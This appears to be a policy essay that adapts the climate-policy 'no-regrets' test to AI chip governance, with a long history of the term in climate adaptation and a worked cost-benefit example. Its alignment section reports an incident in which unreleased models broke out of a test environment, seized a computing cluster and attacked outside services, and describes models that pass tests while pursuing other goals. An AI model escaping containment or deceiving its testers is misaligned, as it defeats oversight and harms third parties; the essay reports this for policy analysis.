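# The No-Regrets Test from Climate Policy, Applied to the Governance of AI Chips

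## AI chip policies and the doubt about whether they will be needed

Developers train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on specialised chips, installed by the tens of thousands in large data centres. Since 2022 the United States has restricted where the most advanced of these chips may go, and officials and researchers have proposed further rules on reporting their use and tracing them after sale. One motive for such rules is the fear that future AI systems may act in ways their makers neither intend nor can stop. Governments would then want a way to slow AI development or police an agreement about it. Nobody knows whether that danger will arise, which raises the question of whether systems to monitor and control AI chips would be worth building even if it never does.

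In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims in an August 2026 report. It found the risks hard to evaluate on existing evidence but serious enough to justify some preparation.

### Why chips give governments a handle

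Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare it with the other inputs to AI: data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns from data) and human talent. Compute stands out because adding more of it has reliably produced more capable models. The amount used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in thirteen years. Over the same period, the performance a developer could buy at a given price doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips.

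Purchases on that scale are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware, and drew as much power as 250,000 households. A building that houses such a system needs permits and a grid connection, and it is visible in satellite images. An inspector can count the chips inside and calculate their combined computing power from their specifications. Whoever holds the chips can also stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable.

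TSMC of Taiwan produces roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. To print circuits onto silicon, TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government that wants to influence the flow of chips can therefore start with a handful of companies.

Unlike chips, data and algorithms are easy to copy once published, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A trained model is also a file that a thief can steal or its owner can release, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on the use of trained models need support from rules on training, the stage at which developers most need large numbers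 of chips. They used their own judgement, rather than measurements, to rate each input and the trained model on four properties that make something easier to govern.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of detecting it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Ease of excluding people from it | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measuring it | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
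| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Governing AI through chips has limits. A satellite image can show a data centre but not which calculations its chips are running. Some narrow but dangerous AI models need little compute. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, perhaps tenfold or more each year according to the Institute for Progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that developers and traders will get round any single point of control, including chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress and evasion weaken compute policy. Much therefore depends on whether the most capable models of the day continue to need so many chips that a government can detect their development in advance, even as last year's abilities come to need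 far fewer.

### Three policies

Compute reporting requires AI developers, and the cloud companies that rent chips to them, to tell a government about large training runs or large data centres. In the design the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud company would confirm that notice before granting access to the chips, and small training runs would be exempt. A US order of October 2023, no longer in force, had a similar main requirement. The government learns who is training large models, where, and on what scale. It learns what a model can do only if the company must also hand over test results, so the amount of compute serves as a rough stand-in for risk.

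Chips can be tracked after sale through a registry or by checking their location. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) proposed a registry in which companies notify the US Commerce Department whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes a way to check location in which trusted servers send a signal to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that this would identify only the country a chip is in, which is still far more than US officials know at present. A government may also want to know who uses a chip and what for, since a chip in a permitted country can still serve a forbidden customer. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip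 Exports* separates these checks from checks on location.

Export controls forbid companies to send certain chips, or the machines that make them, to particular countries or buyers without a government licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the American aim as restricting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them, while sustaining the US lead. Export controls are meant to prevent transfers, whereas reporting and tracking supply information. A customer can avoid importing chips by renting them in a third country. The newest US rule, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), tries to close this route.

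### Alignment difficulty

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. Developers train a modern model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it and correct the problems they find. Alignment difficulty is how hard alignment is to achieve, especially for systems more capable than today's.

If alignment is easy, training and testing will catch serious faults even as systems improve. If it is hard, a system might pass every test and still pursue a different goal once deployed, or the methods of correction might fail just as the system becomes too capable to contain. Researchers cannot yet tell how hard alignment is by examining a model's inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current interpretability techniques inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to other parties.

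The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters, and then attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that a leading developer could not fully control the models it already had, but it does not show whether the problem will shrink with better engineering or grow as models become more capable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* notes that experts differ widely on how near and how severe the risks from advanced AI are, and recommends policies that hold up across many scenarios.

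The value of chip policies depends on how hard alignment proves to be. If it proves easy, nobody will need to stop a training run for fear of losing control of the resulting model, and all three policies will lose part of their purpose. But a government may still want to find out who trained a model that criminals are using, catch chip smugglers, or limit a military rival's computing power.

If the problem proves hard, governments may want developers to slow down while researchers work on it. But a company that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Countries face the same difficulty. Each would gain by breaking an agreement that the others kept, so each will want a way to verify the others' compliance before it signs. The Institute for Progress points to nuclear arms control, where countries often would not make an agreement unless they could verify it.

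Compute is the most practical thing to check. If two governments agreed to limit large training runs, inspectors could compare cloud companies' reports with the limit, and a chip registry would make it harder to equip a secret data centre. Export controls could also help by giving the leading country time. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI compute and that its models are about eight months ahead. It suggests that American companies could use a longer lead to move some of their chips from racing to safety research. Without better ways to verify an agreement, the institute expects governments to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres.

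Reporting and tracking would not be enough for every agreement. Limiting particular kinds of AI research would require some way to check what chips are computing, ideally without exposing a company's secrets. The Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people in the world working on that technology. Expert estimates recorded by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for building such checks into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A temporary slowdown may not help either. It is most valuable if alignment is hard but can be solved with more research. If more research can't solve it, the slowdown only postpones the harm, and any agreement would have to last.

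The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects advanced on-chip checks to take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's chips. A government that waits until the danger is clear may finish too late, so it has to decide before anyone knows how hard alignment is.

### A leak, a smoke alarm and fire cover

In climate policy, a "no-regrets" measure is one whose benefits at least equal its costs whether or not the feared harm occurs. Fixing a dripping pipe is a household example. The repair lowers the water bill by more than the plumber charges, so it would pay for itself even if the pipe would have held for another fifty years. It also removes the chance that the pipe will burst and bring down a ceiling.

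If a house never catches fire, its smoke alarm has cost the owner a few pounds and some annoyance from false alarms. If the house does catch fire, the alarm may save the family. In everyday speech, this is a "low-regrets" measure, one that may lose a little in the harmless case but gains a great deal in the harmful one. Some writers use the phrase more strictly, for a measure that brings a net benefit today and across a range of possible futures. A smoke alarm would fail this stricter test because it brings no net benefit if the house never burns.

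Fire insurance costs money every year, and most people who buy it never make a large claim. A couple who pay for thirty years without a fire end up poorer, but they were still right to buy it if the price was reasonable for the risk, because they bought it for the case in which the house burned. An insurance measure, in this sense, is one that brings a net loss in the harmless case and a net gain in the harmful one. Its premium is the loss in the harmless case, after counting any side benefits. There is no sharp line between a cheap insurance policy and a smoke alarm. A chip policy shares this pattern of gains and losses, but it would have to prevent or limit the damage, whereas fire insurance pays out afterward.

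The cost of a measure can change which class it belongs to. If a leak is behind a tiled wall and repairing it means rebuilding the bathroom, the savings on water will not cover the repair. Chip policies are just as sensitive to their details. Sastry and colleagues warn that subtle choices in design and implementation could determine whether a compute policy does more good than harm. For example, a reporting rule that covers a few very large developers has different costs and benefits from one that also covers university laboratories.

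Writers on AI policy already use this vocabulary or something close to it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends building up the government's ability to respond while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term, and argues that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. A shorter version of the Institute for Progress report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), sets five conditions for a measure. One is that it should impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely, so both low-cost precautions and measures that are useful anyway can meet it. The 23 measures include a chip registry, compulsory location checks and tighter export controls.

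The difference between a no-regrets policy and insurance matters most to people who doubt the danger from AI. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can support a no-regrets policy without changing their mind, because it is useful even if the danger never arises. To persuade the same person to support a policy that is useful only as insurance, an advocate has to discuss how likely the danger is.

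## How climate policy came to use "no-regrets" and "low-regrets"

Advocates of climate policy also had to persuade doubters. By the late 1980s most climate scientists expected carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas to warm the planet, but they could not tell governments how fast the warming would come or how it would affect a particular region. *The Greenhouse Effect: Science and Policy* (1989), by the American climatologist Stephen Schneider, recommended acting before those answers arrived. It proposed a "tie-in strategy" of starting with measures that bring widely agreed benefits even if the predicted warming never comes. Energy efficiency was the usual example. A factory that burns less coal emits less carbon dioxide, but it also causes less acid rain and spends less on fuel.

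### A reason to act and a reason to stop

On 30 January 1989, ten days into George H. W. Bush's presidency, Secretary of State James Baker took a similar position when he addressed the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, Baker told delegates that the world probably could not wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty. He wanted immediate attention to energy conservation, reforestation and harmful chemical emissions. He also said that, while research continued, the first steps should be worth taking whatever it found.

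Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, thought energy efficiency was critically important but insufficient. He pointed out that fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy, and that forecasters expected their use in industrial countries to grow by another 15% by 2000. Limiting warming would take substantial reductions, which meant difficult decisions about switching to other fuels.

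Baker's principle can be used in two ways. It can give people who doubt the climate science a reason to act, because a measure justified on other grounds is worth taking even if the scientists are wrong. A government can also make it a condition that every climate measure must meet, which rules out any measure that would cost money if there were no warming, however much damage it might prevent if there were. Using the principle in the first way doesn't commit anyone to the second. A government can adopt measures that pay for themselves and still spend money on others as insurance against warming.

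The Bush administration moved towards the second use. Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part II* (2015) reprints an account of how the president's aides treated global warming and another environmental problem around 1990. On the other problem, Bush came to support an international aid fund, partly because American chemical companies expected poorer countries to buy their new products with the money, and partly because Baker warned that resisting the fund was complicating relations with European allies. Neither pressure existed on global warming. The aides considered the science shaky and believed that European proposals to burn less coal and oil would disadvantage American industry.

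By then the principle was known as "no regrets." *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991), co-written by Bush's White House counsel, C. Boyden Gray, and published in the journal *Foreign Policy*, set out the administration's international proposals. *January 30, 1989*, a post on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, treats the slogan as a compromise meant to keep supporters and opponents of action together. The compromise did not last long. The administration threatened to stay away from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro if the climate treaty included targets and timetables for rich countries' emissions, and the treaty that governments signed there contained no binding cuts.

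### Leaving the climate out of the count

The IPCC gave the slogan an exact meaning in its second assessment report, published in 1995. A measure for cutting emissions is "no-regrets" if its benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, equal or exceed its cost to society without counting the benefits of slowing climate change. The IPCC noted that people also called these "measures worth doing anyway".

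Suppose a hospital replaces an old boiler for £100,000. Over its life, the new boiler saves £80,000 of fuel and prevents £30,000 worth of illness among neighbours by emitting less soot. Society gains £110,000 for £100,000, so the replacement is a no-regrets measure, worthwhile even if carbon dioxide turned out to be harmless. The hospital itself loses £20,000, so it may well keep the old boiler. If the soot had done only £10,000 of harm, the replacement would fail the test. It might still be worth buying, but its supporters would have to show that the climate benefit justified the extra expense.

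In its 1995 report, the IPCC also addressed the question that had divided Baker and Bolin. It judged that countries could improve their energy efficiency by perhaps 10% to 30% beyond existing trends over two to three decades, at no net cost or at a profit. But it treated such no-regrets measures as a starting point for governments, because the risk of climate damage, people's dislike of risk and the case for precaution gave reasons to go further.

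By its 2007 assessment, the IPCC also had a shorter definition, under which a no-regrets policy is one that brings net social or economic benefits whether or not human-caused climate change occurs. For emission cuts, this is almost equivalent to the 1995 definition, because if there is no warming to prevent, a measure must be justified by its other benefits. (A measure that exactly breaks even meets only the 1995 definition.) But the shorter definition also covers policies that don't affect emissions, such as flood defences, and by 2007 many people using the term had such policies in mind.

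### From cutting emissions to coping with the weather

Adaptation means adjusting to a changing climate, for example by building drains for heavier rain, while mitigation means limiting the change. Adaptation planners face more local uncertainty than Baker's delegates did. They may accept that the world is warming but not know whether a particular valley will become wetter or drier by 2060.

The UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), which advised organisations on preparing for climate change, built its guidance around this difficulty. Its 2003 framework took planners through eight stages, from identifying the problem to reviewing the results, which they repeated as knowledge improved. The Center for Science and Technology Policy Research's *Ogmius Newsletter* (2003) describes no-regret options as central to that framework because they bring benefits under any foreseeable climate.

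UKCIP's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) defines no-regrets options as measures that deliver net social and economic benefits whatever the extent of future climate change. Many qualify because the present climate already does harm. Britain had floods, droughts and heatwaves before climate change became a concern, and raised electrical sockets and water-resistant floors reduce flood damage whatever caused the flood. The move from mitigation to adaptation therefore made the test easier to pass. If emissions turned out to be harmless, cutting them would have no climate benefit, but protection against existing weather would still have value.

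UKCIP also defined low-regrets options, which have relatively low costs and possibly large benefits, though the benefits come mainly if the climate changes as projected. One of its examples is leaving "headroom" in a new building so that ventilation or drainage can be added later. If summers never get hotter, the owner has paid a little for unused space. *Degrees of Change*, a Canadian report on climate risks, similarly describes low-regret options as costing so little that nobody will much mind the expense if they turn out to be unnecessary.

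The IPCC used the phrase differently in its special report on extreme weather. The *SREX Summary for Policymakers* (2011) calls measures low-regrets if they provide benefits under both the current climate and a range of future climate scenarios. Its examples include early warning systems, land-use planning, better sanitation and the enforcement of building codes. IPCC (2014) defines a low-regrets policy in nearly the same words but requires the benefits to be net.

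The IPCC and UKCIP therefore use "low-regrets" differently. The IPCC uses the strict, or range, sense, in which a measure must bring a net benefit today. UKCIP uses the everyday, or low-cost, sense, which allows a small loss. Headroom in a building is low-regrets by UKCIP's definition but not by the IPCC's, unless the owner has a present use for the space. Of the two senses, only the range sense gives someone who expects no harmful change a reason to agree to a measure. The range sense is close to no-regrets, but a no-regrets measure must bring a net benefit in every future considered, while a low-regrets measure in the range sense must do so only in the present climate and a good spread of others.

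British bodies added further variations. *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions* (Martin, 2023) collected several of them for the Scottish Government, including one from the City of London Corporation, the authority for London's financial district, and one from the Adaptation Sub-Committee, which advised the UK government. The Adaptation Sub-Committee used a single definition for "no-regrets" and "low-regrets". *Adaptation in the UK* (Ranger, Millner and colleagues, 2010) required no-regrets options to bring benefits under any climate scenario, and added the condition that they leave people free to respond differently later. It relaxed the condition on cost. According to a footnote, such an option need not be no-regrets in terms of cost, so it could bring benefits in every future and still not repay what it cost.

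| Source | "No-regrets" | "Low-regrets" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1995 | Benefits to society at least equal costs, leaving out climate benefits | – |
| IPCC, 2007 | Net benefits whether or not human-caused climate change occurs | – |
| IPCC, 2014 | – | Net benefits in the current climate and a range of future ones (range sense) |
| UKCIP, 2007 | Net benefits whatever the extent of climate change | Fairly low cost, possibly large benefits, mostly if the climate changes (low-cost sense) |
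| City of London Corporation, 2010 | Benefits exceed costs whatever the extent of climate change | Low cost, possibly large benefits under climate change (low-cost sense) |
| Ranger and colleagues, 2010 | Benefits under any climate scenario, without limiting later flexibility | – |
| Adaptation Sub-Committee, 2011 | Cost-effective today, not very sensitive to exact projections, with side benefits or no hard trade-offs | Same definition (close to the range sense) |

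Even bodies with clear definitions applied them loosely. UKCIP lists avoiding construction on flood plains as a no-regrets option and restricting development in flood-prone areas as a low-regrets one, although the two are hard to tell apart. The City of London's plan, as Martin reproduces it, puts rainwater harvesting under three of its four headings. Investigating the cost of harvesting systems for the Corporation's own properties is no-regret, requiring them in new developments is low-regret, and investigating whether buildings and gardens could have them is win-win, the label for measures that help with adaptation and have another benefit. These distinctions make some sense, since a feasibility study costs much less than a compulsory water tank. But neither list gives figures for each measure's costs or returns, so a reader cannot check the classifications.

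The terminology has kept changing. CS-NOW, a research project for the British government, uses "no/low regret" for actions with little or no trade-off between adaptation and mitigation, which leaves out the comparison of costs and benefits. Within the IPCC, the emphasis has moved towards "robust" policies. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces that change over six rounds of assessment. It explains that analysts test policies against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably across them, instead of the one that does best in the future they think most likely. A robust policy may lose money if the climate stays as it is, so robustness is a looser standard than no-regrets.

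### Hallegatte's five strategies

*Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), by the French economist Stéphane Hallegatte, lists no-regret measures among five ways to make decisions without a reliable forecast. The paper starts with the problem of long-lived investments, such as a bridge or a housing estate, which must suit both today's climate and the climate several decades from now. Designing for the whole range is expensive, and engineers can't rely on any single climate model to predict which part of it to expect. Hallegatte therefore recommends using the five methods to find designs that hold up reasonably well across possible climates.

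One approach is to choose no-regret strategies, which bring benefits even without climate change. In slides from a later talk, Hallegatte (2010) puts most measures to reduce disaster risk in this group, along with better building norms. Another approach is to prefer reversible choices. A city that refuses permission to build on a flood plain can grant it the next year if the risk proves smaller than expected, but it can't easily remove a suburb once it is built.

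A planner can also add a safety margin where it is cheap. Hallegatte gives the example of drainage in Copenhagen, where larger pipes add little to the price of a new drain, but digging up the street later to replace pipes that are too small is very expensive. Such a margin is low-regrets in the low-cost sense, and Hallegatte lists it separately from no-regret strategies.

The remaining two strategies are "soft" measures and shorter decision horizons. Soft measures, such as insurance schemes and long-term planning bodies, tend to leave less infrastructure behind if they prove mistaken. Shortening the decision horizon can mean building cheaper, shorter-lived houses where the risk may change, so that their replacements can suit the climate at that time.

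The slides consider how much to prepare buildings in Paris for a hotter climate, on the assumption that better information about the future climate arrives in 2025. If builders prepare too little and the city becomes much hotter, residents face higher energy costs and less comfort, and owners must either pay for large retrofits or keep unsuitable buildings. If builders prepare for heat that never comes, they waste the money spent between 2010 and 2025. A no-regret measure avoids this trade-off. The other four strategies are for cases where no-regret measures are unavailable or insufficient.

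### Leaks and storm warnings

Leak repair appears on almost every list of no-regrets measures. UKCIP includes it, and Ranger and colleagues also recommend it because reducing demand on reservoirs can give a water company more time before it has to commit to a new one. In Lisbon, where faults in ageing pipes were a main cause of water loss, the utility EPAL built a monitoring system to show its repair crews where to dig. Climate-ADAPT's *Private investment in a leakage monitoring program to cope with water scarcity* reports that EPAL initially aimed to cut the water that earned no revenue from 25% of the supply to below 15%, and the utility did better than that. The company benefits even if the climate does not become drier, because it saves the cost of treating and pumping water that it never sells.

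But no single benefit-cost ratio can describe leak repair, because the return falls as the work goes on. Crews fix the large, easily found leaks first, then spend more and more to save each additional litre, until the next repair costs more than the water is worth. British water regulators used to set targets by looking for that point, which they called the economic level of leakage. A programme that goes beyond it, or begins with very expensive equipment, can lose money. *Water Loss as Strategic Risk*, a student dissertation by Christopoulou, reports a calculated loss of between €713 million and €886 million for a set of water-saving projects at every conventional discount rate (the rate at which an analyst marks down future savings). A 20% change in the investment cost moved the result by €142 million, far too little to make the projects break even. A dissertation is weak evidence about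 water systems in general, but one such case is enough to show that leak repair has no guaranteed return.

Early warning systems have stronger support. Most places that would use one already have dangerous storms or floods, so the benefits begin at once. Published benefit-cost ratios range from about 2 to 5, based on evidence of moderate quality. For better weather and river information more broadly, they range from 2 to 36. The ranges are wide because places differ and analysts counted different things, so a ministry choosing between two projects would need its own local estimates. Even at the low end, though, the benefits are about twice the costs. The Global Commission on Adaptation estimated in *Adapt Now* (2019) that 24 hours' notice of a storm or heatwave can cut the resulting damage by 30%.

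These figures also show why a low-regrets measure in the range sense can be expensive. A national network of weather radars can cost a great deal and still qualify easily, because this sense depends on the return in today's climate, but it might not qualify in the low-cost sense.

### The argument over free energy savings

Energy efficiency was the original no-regrets measure, and the one researchers have tested hardest. Engineers listed every available improvement, from loft insulation to better motors, and subtracted the value of the energy each would save from its installation cost. A great many had a negative net cost, meaning they would save more than they cost, so the supply of no-regrets improvements looked enormous. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in *Unlocking Energy Efficiency in the U.S. Economy* (2009) that the United States could spend $520 billion on such improvements by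 2020 and save more than $1.2 trillion in energy.

Economists asked why households and companies had not already made these savings if they were that large. Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Energy-Efficiency Gap* (1994), separated two kinds of answer. The first is that markets fail. A landlord who pays for insulation while the tenant pays the heating bill has little reason to insulate, and a buyer who can't tell a well-insulated house from a draughty one will not pay extra for it. In such cases, government intervention could leave society better off. The second is that the engineers overlooked drawbacks of the improvements. Builders disrupt the house, owners spend time finding and supervising them, and the new equipment may perform worse in a family home than in a laboratory. If those drawbacks are real, people who decline the improvements may be making a sensible decision, and the savings are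 not free.

Arguments of this kind are difficult to settle with ordinary data, because people who choose to insulate their homes differ from people who don't. They may care more about energy, or be about to change their habits for some other reason. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram addressed this problem with a randomised experiment, described in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018). They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest American programme of its type, which gives low-income households free insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces. The work was worth roughly $5,000 per home on average.

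The researchers could not force anyone to take part and did not want to deny help to families who asked for it, so they randomised encouragement. They picked a group by lottery from a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households, then used home visits, repeated phone calls and help with the paperwork to encourage its members to apply. Everyone else could apply in the usual way. A little under 6% of the encouraged households had their homes weatherised, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each additional home weatherised.

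The lottery made the two groups alike in everything except the encouragement, so any difference in their average energy use had to come from the extra homes that took part. The researchers could then calculate the effect on those homes. If, say, the encouraged group used 1% less energy on average and its participation rate was 5 percentage points higher, the extra homes must have cut their use by about 20% on average.

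Weatherization cut energy use in participating homes by roughly 10% to 20%, but the work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved over its lifetime. The engineering models that the programme used to select improvements had predicted savings more than three times as large as the real ones. Those two ratios imply predicted savings of around $1.50 for each dollar spent, compared with actual savings of about 50 cents. The researchers also checked whether families had used the cheaper heating to keep their homes warmer, a benefit that energy bills miss, but found no significant rise in indoor temperature. Even with the value of lower emissions included, carbon dioxide among them, the average return was about minus 7.8% a year.

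By that count the programme was not a no-regrets policy, and its costs exceeded its benefits even when the climate benefits were included. Take-up was also low. Households turned down free work worth several thousand dollars even after a stranger had come to the door to explain it, which suggests that taking part was a substantial burden that the engineers' calculations had omitted.

Defenders of the programme had three main replies. One was about which benefits the researchers had counted. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which evaluated the programme for the US Department of Energy, put its health and household benefits at about $14,000 per home, including those from fewer asthma attacks, fires and deaths from extreme cold and heat. If that figure is right, weatherization comfortably passes the no-regrets test even without counting climate benefits. But much of the total comes from placing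 a high value on a small number of avoided deaths, which the evaluators inferred from surveys without random assignment. The estimate is therefore less secure than the one for energy savings, yet whether the programme passes the test depends on it.

Another reply was that the Michigan results might not generalise. The trial covered one state shortly after federal stimulus money had greatly expanded the programme, and it measured the effect only on families who took part because someone had pressed them to. Later work suggests that some of the failure was avoidable. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues studied the same federal programme in Illinois in *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (2023), and also found savings well short of the forecasts. They traced up to about two-fifths of the shortfall to bias in the engineering models and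 a similar share to poor workmanship. Better supervision could recover the savings lost to poor workmanship, but the savings that the models wrongly predicted were never achievable.

The third reply was that other programmes had done better. *Are Building Codes Effective at Saving Energy?* (Jacobsen and Kotchen, 2013) compared houses in Gainesville, Florida, built just before and after the state tightened its energy code. The newer houses used 4% less electricity and 6% less gas, enough to repay the extra building cost in 3.5 to 6.5 years. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2011) studied letters that told American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. In trials covering 600,000 households, including control groups that received no letters, the letters cut consumption by 2% on average and cost very little to send. Neither result contradicts the one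 from Michigan, because insulation costs less to install during construction than afterwards, and the letters involved no building work.

The market failures are real, and some policies that correct them pay for themselves. The mistake was to treat all energy efficiency measures as worth buying and to rely on forecasts that nobody had checked against actual energy bills. Anyone who claims that a policy costs nothing on balance has to say which version of the policy they mean and where the savings have been observed.

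### Paying today and trapping people later

A measure can pass the test today and still do harm later. One example is what geographers call the levee effect. Suppose a town builds a wall that keeps out the floods it now gets. The wall soon repays its cost by preventing flood damage, and would do so even if the climate didn't change. But the land behind it now looks safe, so developers build there. If the sea rises and a storm sends water over the wall, it floods hundreds of houses that would not otherwise have been built.

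*The Dynamics of Vulnerability* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2015) makes the general argument that measures for coping with today's weather can leave people more vulnerable to tomorrow's climate, although planners often assume, sometimes rightly, that such measures are a good first step. People respond to protection by changing where they live and what they grow, and those changes can leave them more exposed to conditions that the protection was never meant to handle. If a reservoir carries farmers through ordinary dry years, they may plant thirstier crops and then lose more than before in a drought long enough to empty the reservoir.

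This weakens the claim that a measure brings benefits in every future, because once people have adjusted to it, the measure may do more harm than good in the harsher futures. It also explains why Ranger and colleagues added the condition that a no-regrets option must not limit flexibility to cope with later change. Under most of the other definitions, an analyst who looked only at the early benefits could approve the town's wall without considering what would happen behind it.

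*Degrees of Change* makes a similar recommendation for decisions with long consequences, such as zoning, siting heavy industry and building infrastructure. It advises governments to favour options they can reverse, and accepts coastal defences only if their designers allow for the changing climate. But a town that builds a wall high enough for four metres of sea-level rise, to avoid building one too low, is left with a wall higher than it needs if the sea rises less.

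One solution is to decide in stages. The Thames Barrier and London's other tidal flood defences will eventually need replacing or raising, at great and unrecoverable expense, and new works might have to last a century. The Thames Estuary 2100 project mapped out several sequences of works, beginning with modest improvements, and left the choice between them to depend on how fast the water rises, so planners did not have to guess the sea level of 2100 and build for it. Ranger and colleagues use the project as their main case study and conclude that the plan is robust to the uncertainty about climate change. It requires someone to keep measuring the river and to start early enough, since a new barrier takes decades to plan and build.

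## What a policy must show to count as no-regrets

Thames Estuary 2100 set out several sequences of flood defence works for different rates of sea-level rise. Anyone who claims that a policy is no-regrets should similarly be able to list possible futures and the policy's net benefit in each.

### The test step by step

The council of a small coastal town might consider three measures: repairing leaks in the water mains, laying a larger culvert (the pipe that carries a stream under the main road) and building a sea wall.

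The council first sets a baseline, its forecast of what will happen without the measure. Unlike a description of the town today, the baseline includes expected changes, such as a rise in sea level or the water company's planned replacement of its worst pipe next year.

Next, the council lists the scenarios it is willing to treat as possible, which here are no climate change, moderate change, and severe change.

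For each measure in each scenario, the council then adds up the costs and benefits to everyone, including those outside its own accounts. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its 2001 assessment, says that analysts should in principle count external effects as well as internal ones. For example, if workers close the main road to lay the culvert, drivers' lost time counts as a cost.

Costs usually come early and benefits late, so the council also needs a discount rate. Avoiding £1 million of flood damage fifty years from now is worth about £610,000 today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about £34,000 at 7%. A measure that pays off slowly can therefore pass the test at the lower rate and fail it at the higher one.

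The last step is subtraction. If B(a, s) is the total benefit of measure a in scenario s, and C(a, s) is its total cost, the net benefit is

NB(a, s) = B(a, s) − C(a, s)

and the measure is no-regrets if NB(a, s) is at least zero for every scenario on the list. Suppose the council's figures, in millions of pounds, are these:

| | No climate change | Moderate change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
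| Leak repair | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Larger culvert | −1 | 3 | 20 |
| Sea wall | −50 | −10 | 200 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only leak repair passes. The culvert fails by £1 million in one scenario, and its £20 million gain under severe change cannot make up for that. Doing nothing scores zero in every scenario because it is the baseline, not because the town is safe. Under severe change the unprotected town might lose hundreds of homes, and the other figures in that column show how much better it does with each measure.

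The test uses no probabilities, which makes it useful when people disagree about the future. Suppose one resident thinks severe change is 90% likely and another thinks it is impossible. Each can calculate a measure's expected net benefit by multiplying each figure in its row by the probability they give that scenario and adding up the results. If no figure is negative, the total can't be negative, whatever the probabilities. Both residents should therefore accept leak repair, provided they agree on the figures. If a measure loses money in even one scenario, someone certain of that scenario has a good reason to oppose it.

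### Leaving out the benefit to the climate

The glossary of the IPCC's 2001 *Working Group III* report gives both the general definition of a no-regrets policy and a narrower one for emission cuts. The narrower definition leaves out the benefit of avoided climate change.

In the notation above, the definition for emission cuts is a special case of the general test. Divide the benefits of an emission cut into the climate damage it avoids, D(a, s), and everything else, K(a, s), such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air. Then

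NB(a, s) = D(a, s) + K(a, s) − C(a, s)

and the IPCC's convention is to leave out D, which is already zero in the scenario where the climate does not change. The convention therefore amounts to applying the general test to the harmless scenario alone.

A policy needs to be checked only in the harmless scenario if it never makes climate damage worse and its other costs and benefits stay the same in every scenario. It will then do at least as well in the harmful scenarios. But the other benefits may change. The hospital boiler described earlier cost £100,000 and returned £110,000 in saved fuel and better health. If winters became so mild that the hospital needed a quarter less heating, the return might fall to £82,500. The boiler would then pass only if the climate damage it prevented was worth at least £17,500.

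### Low-regrets and insurance in the same terms

The IPCC's *WGII AR5 Glossary* (2014) uses the range sense of low-regrets, which requires the net benefit NB(a, s) to be above zero in today's climate and in each of a range of future scenarios. Leak repair meets this requirement. The glossary does not specify how wide the range must be, so a measure with a negative net benefit only under severe climate change could qualify if the analyst considered only scenarios up to moderate change.

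In the low-cost sense, a policy must produce a large gain in a harmful scenario and have an NB(a, s₀) of at least −ε, where s₀ is the harmless scenario and ε is a loss that nobody would much mind. The culvert qualifies if the council sets ε at £1 million or more. A poorer town might set ε below that, and the same culvert would then not qualify.

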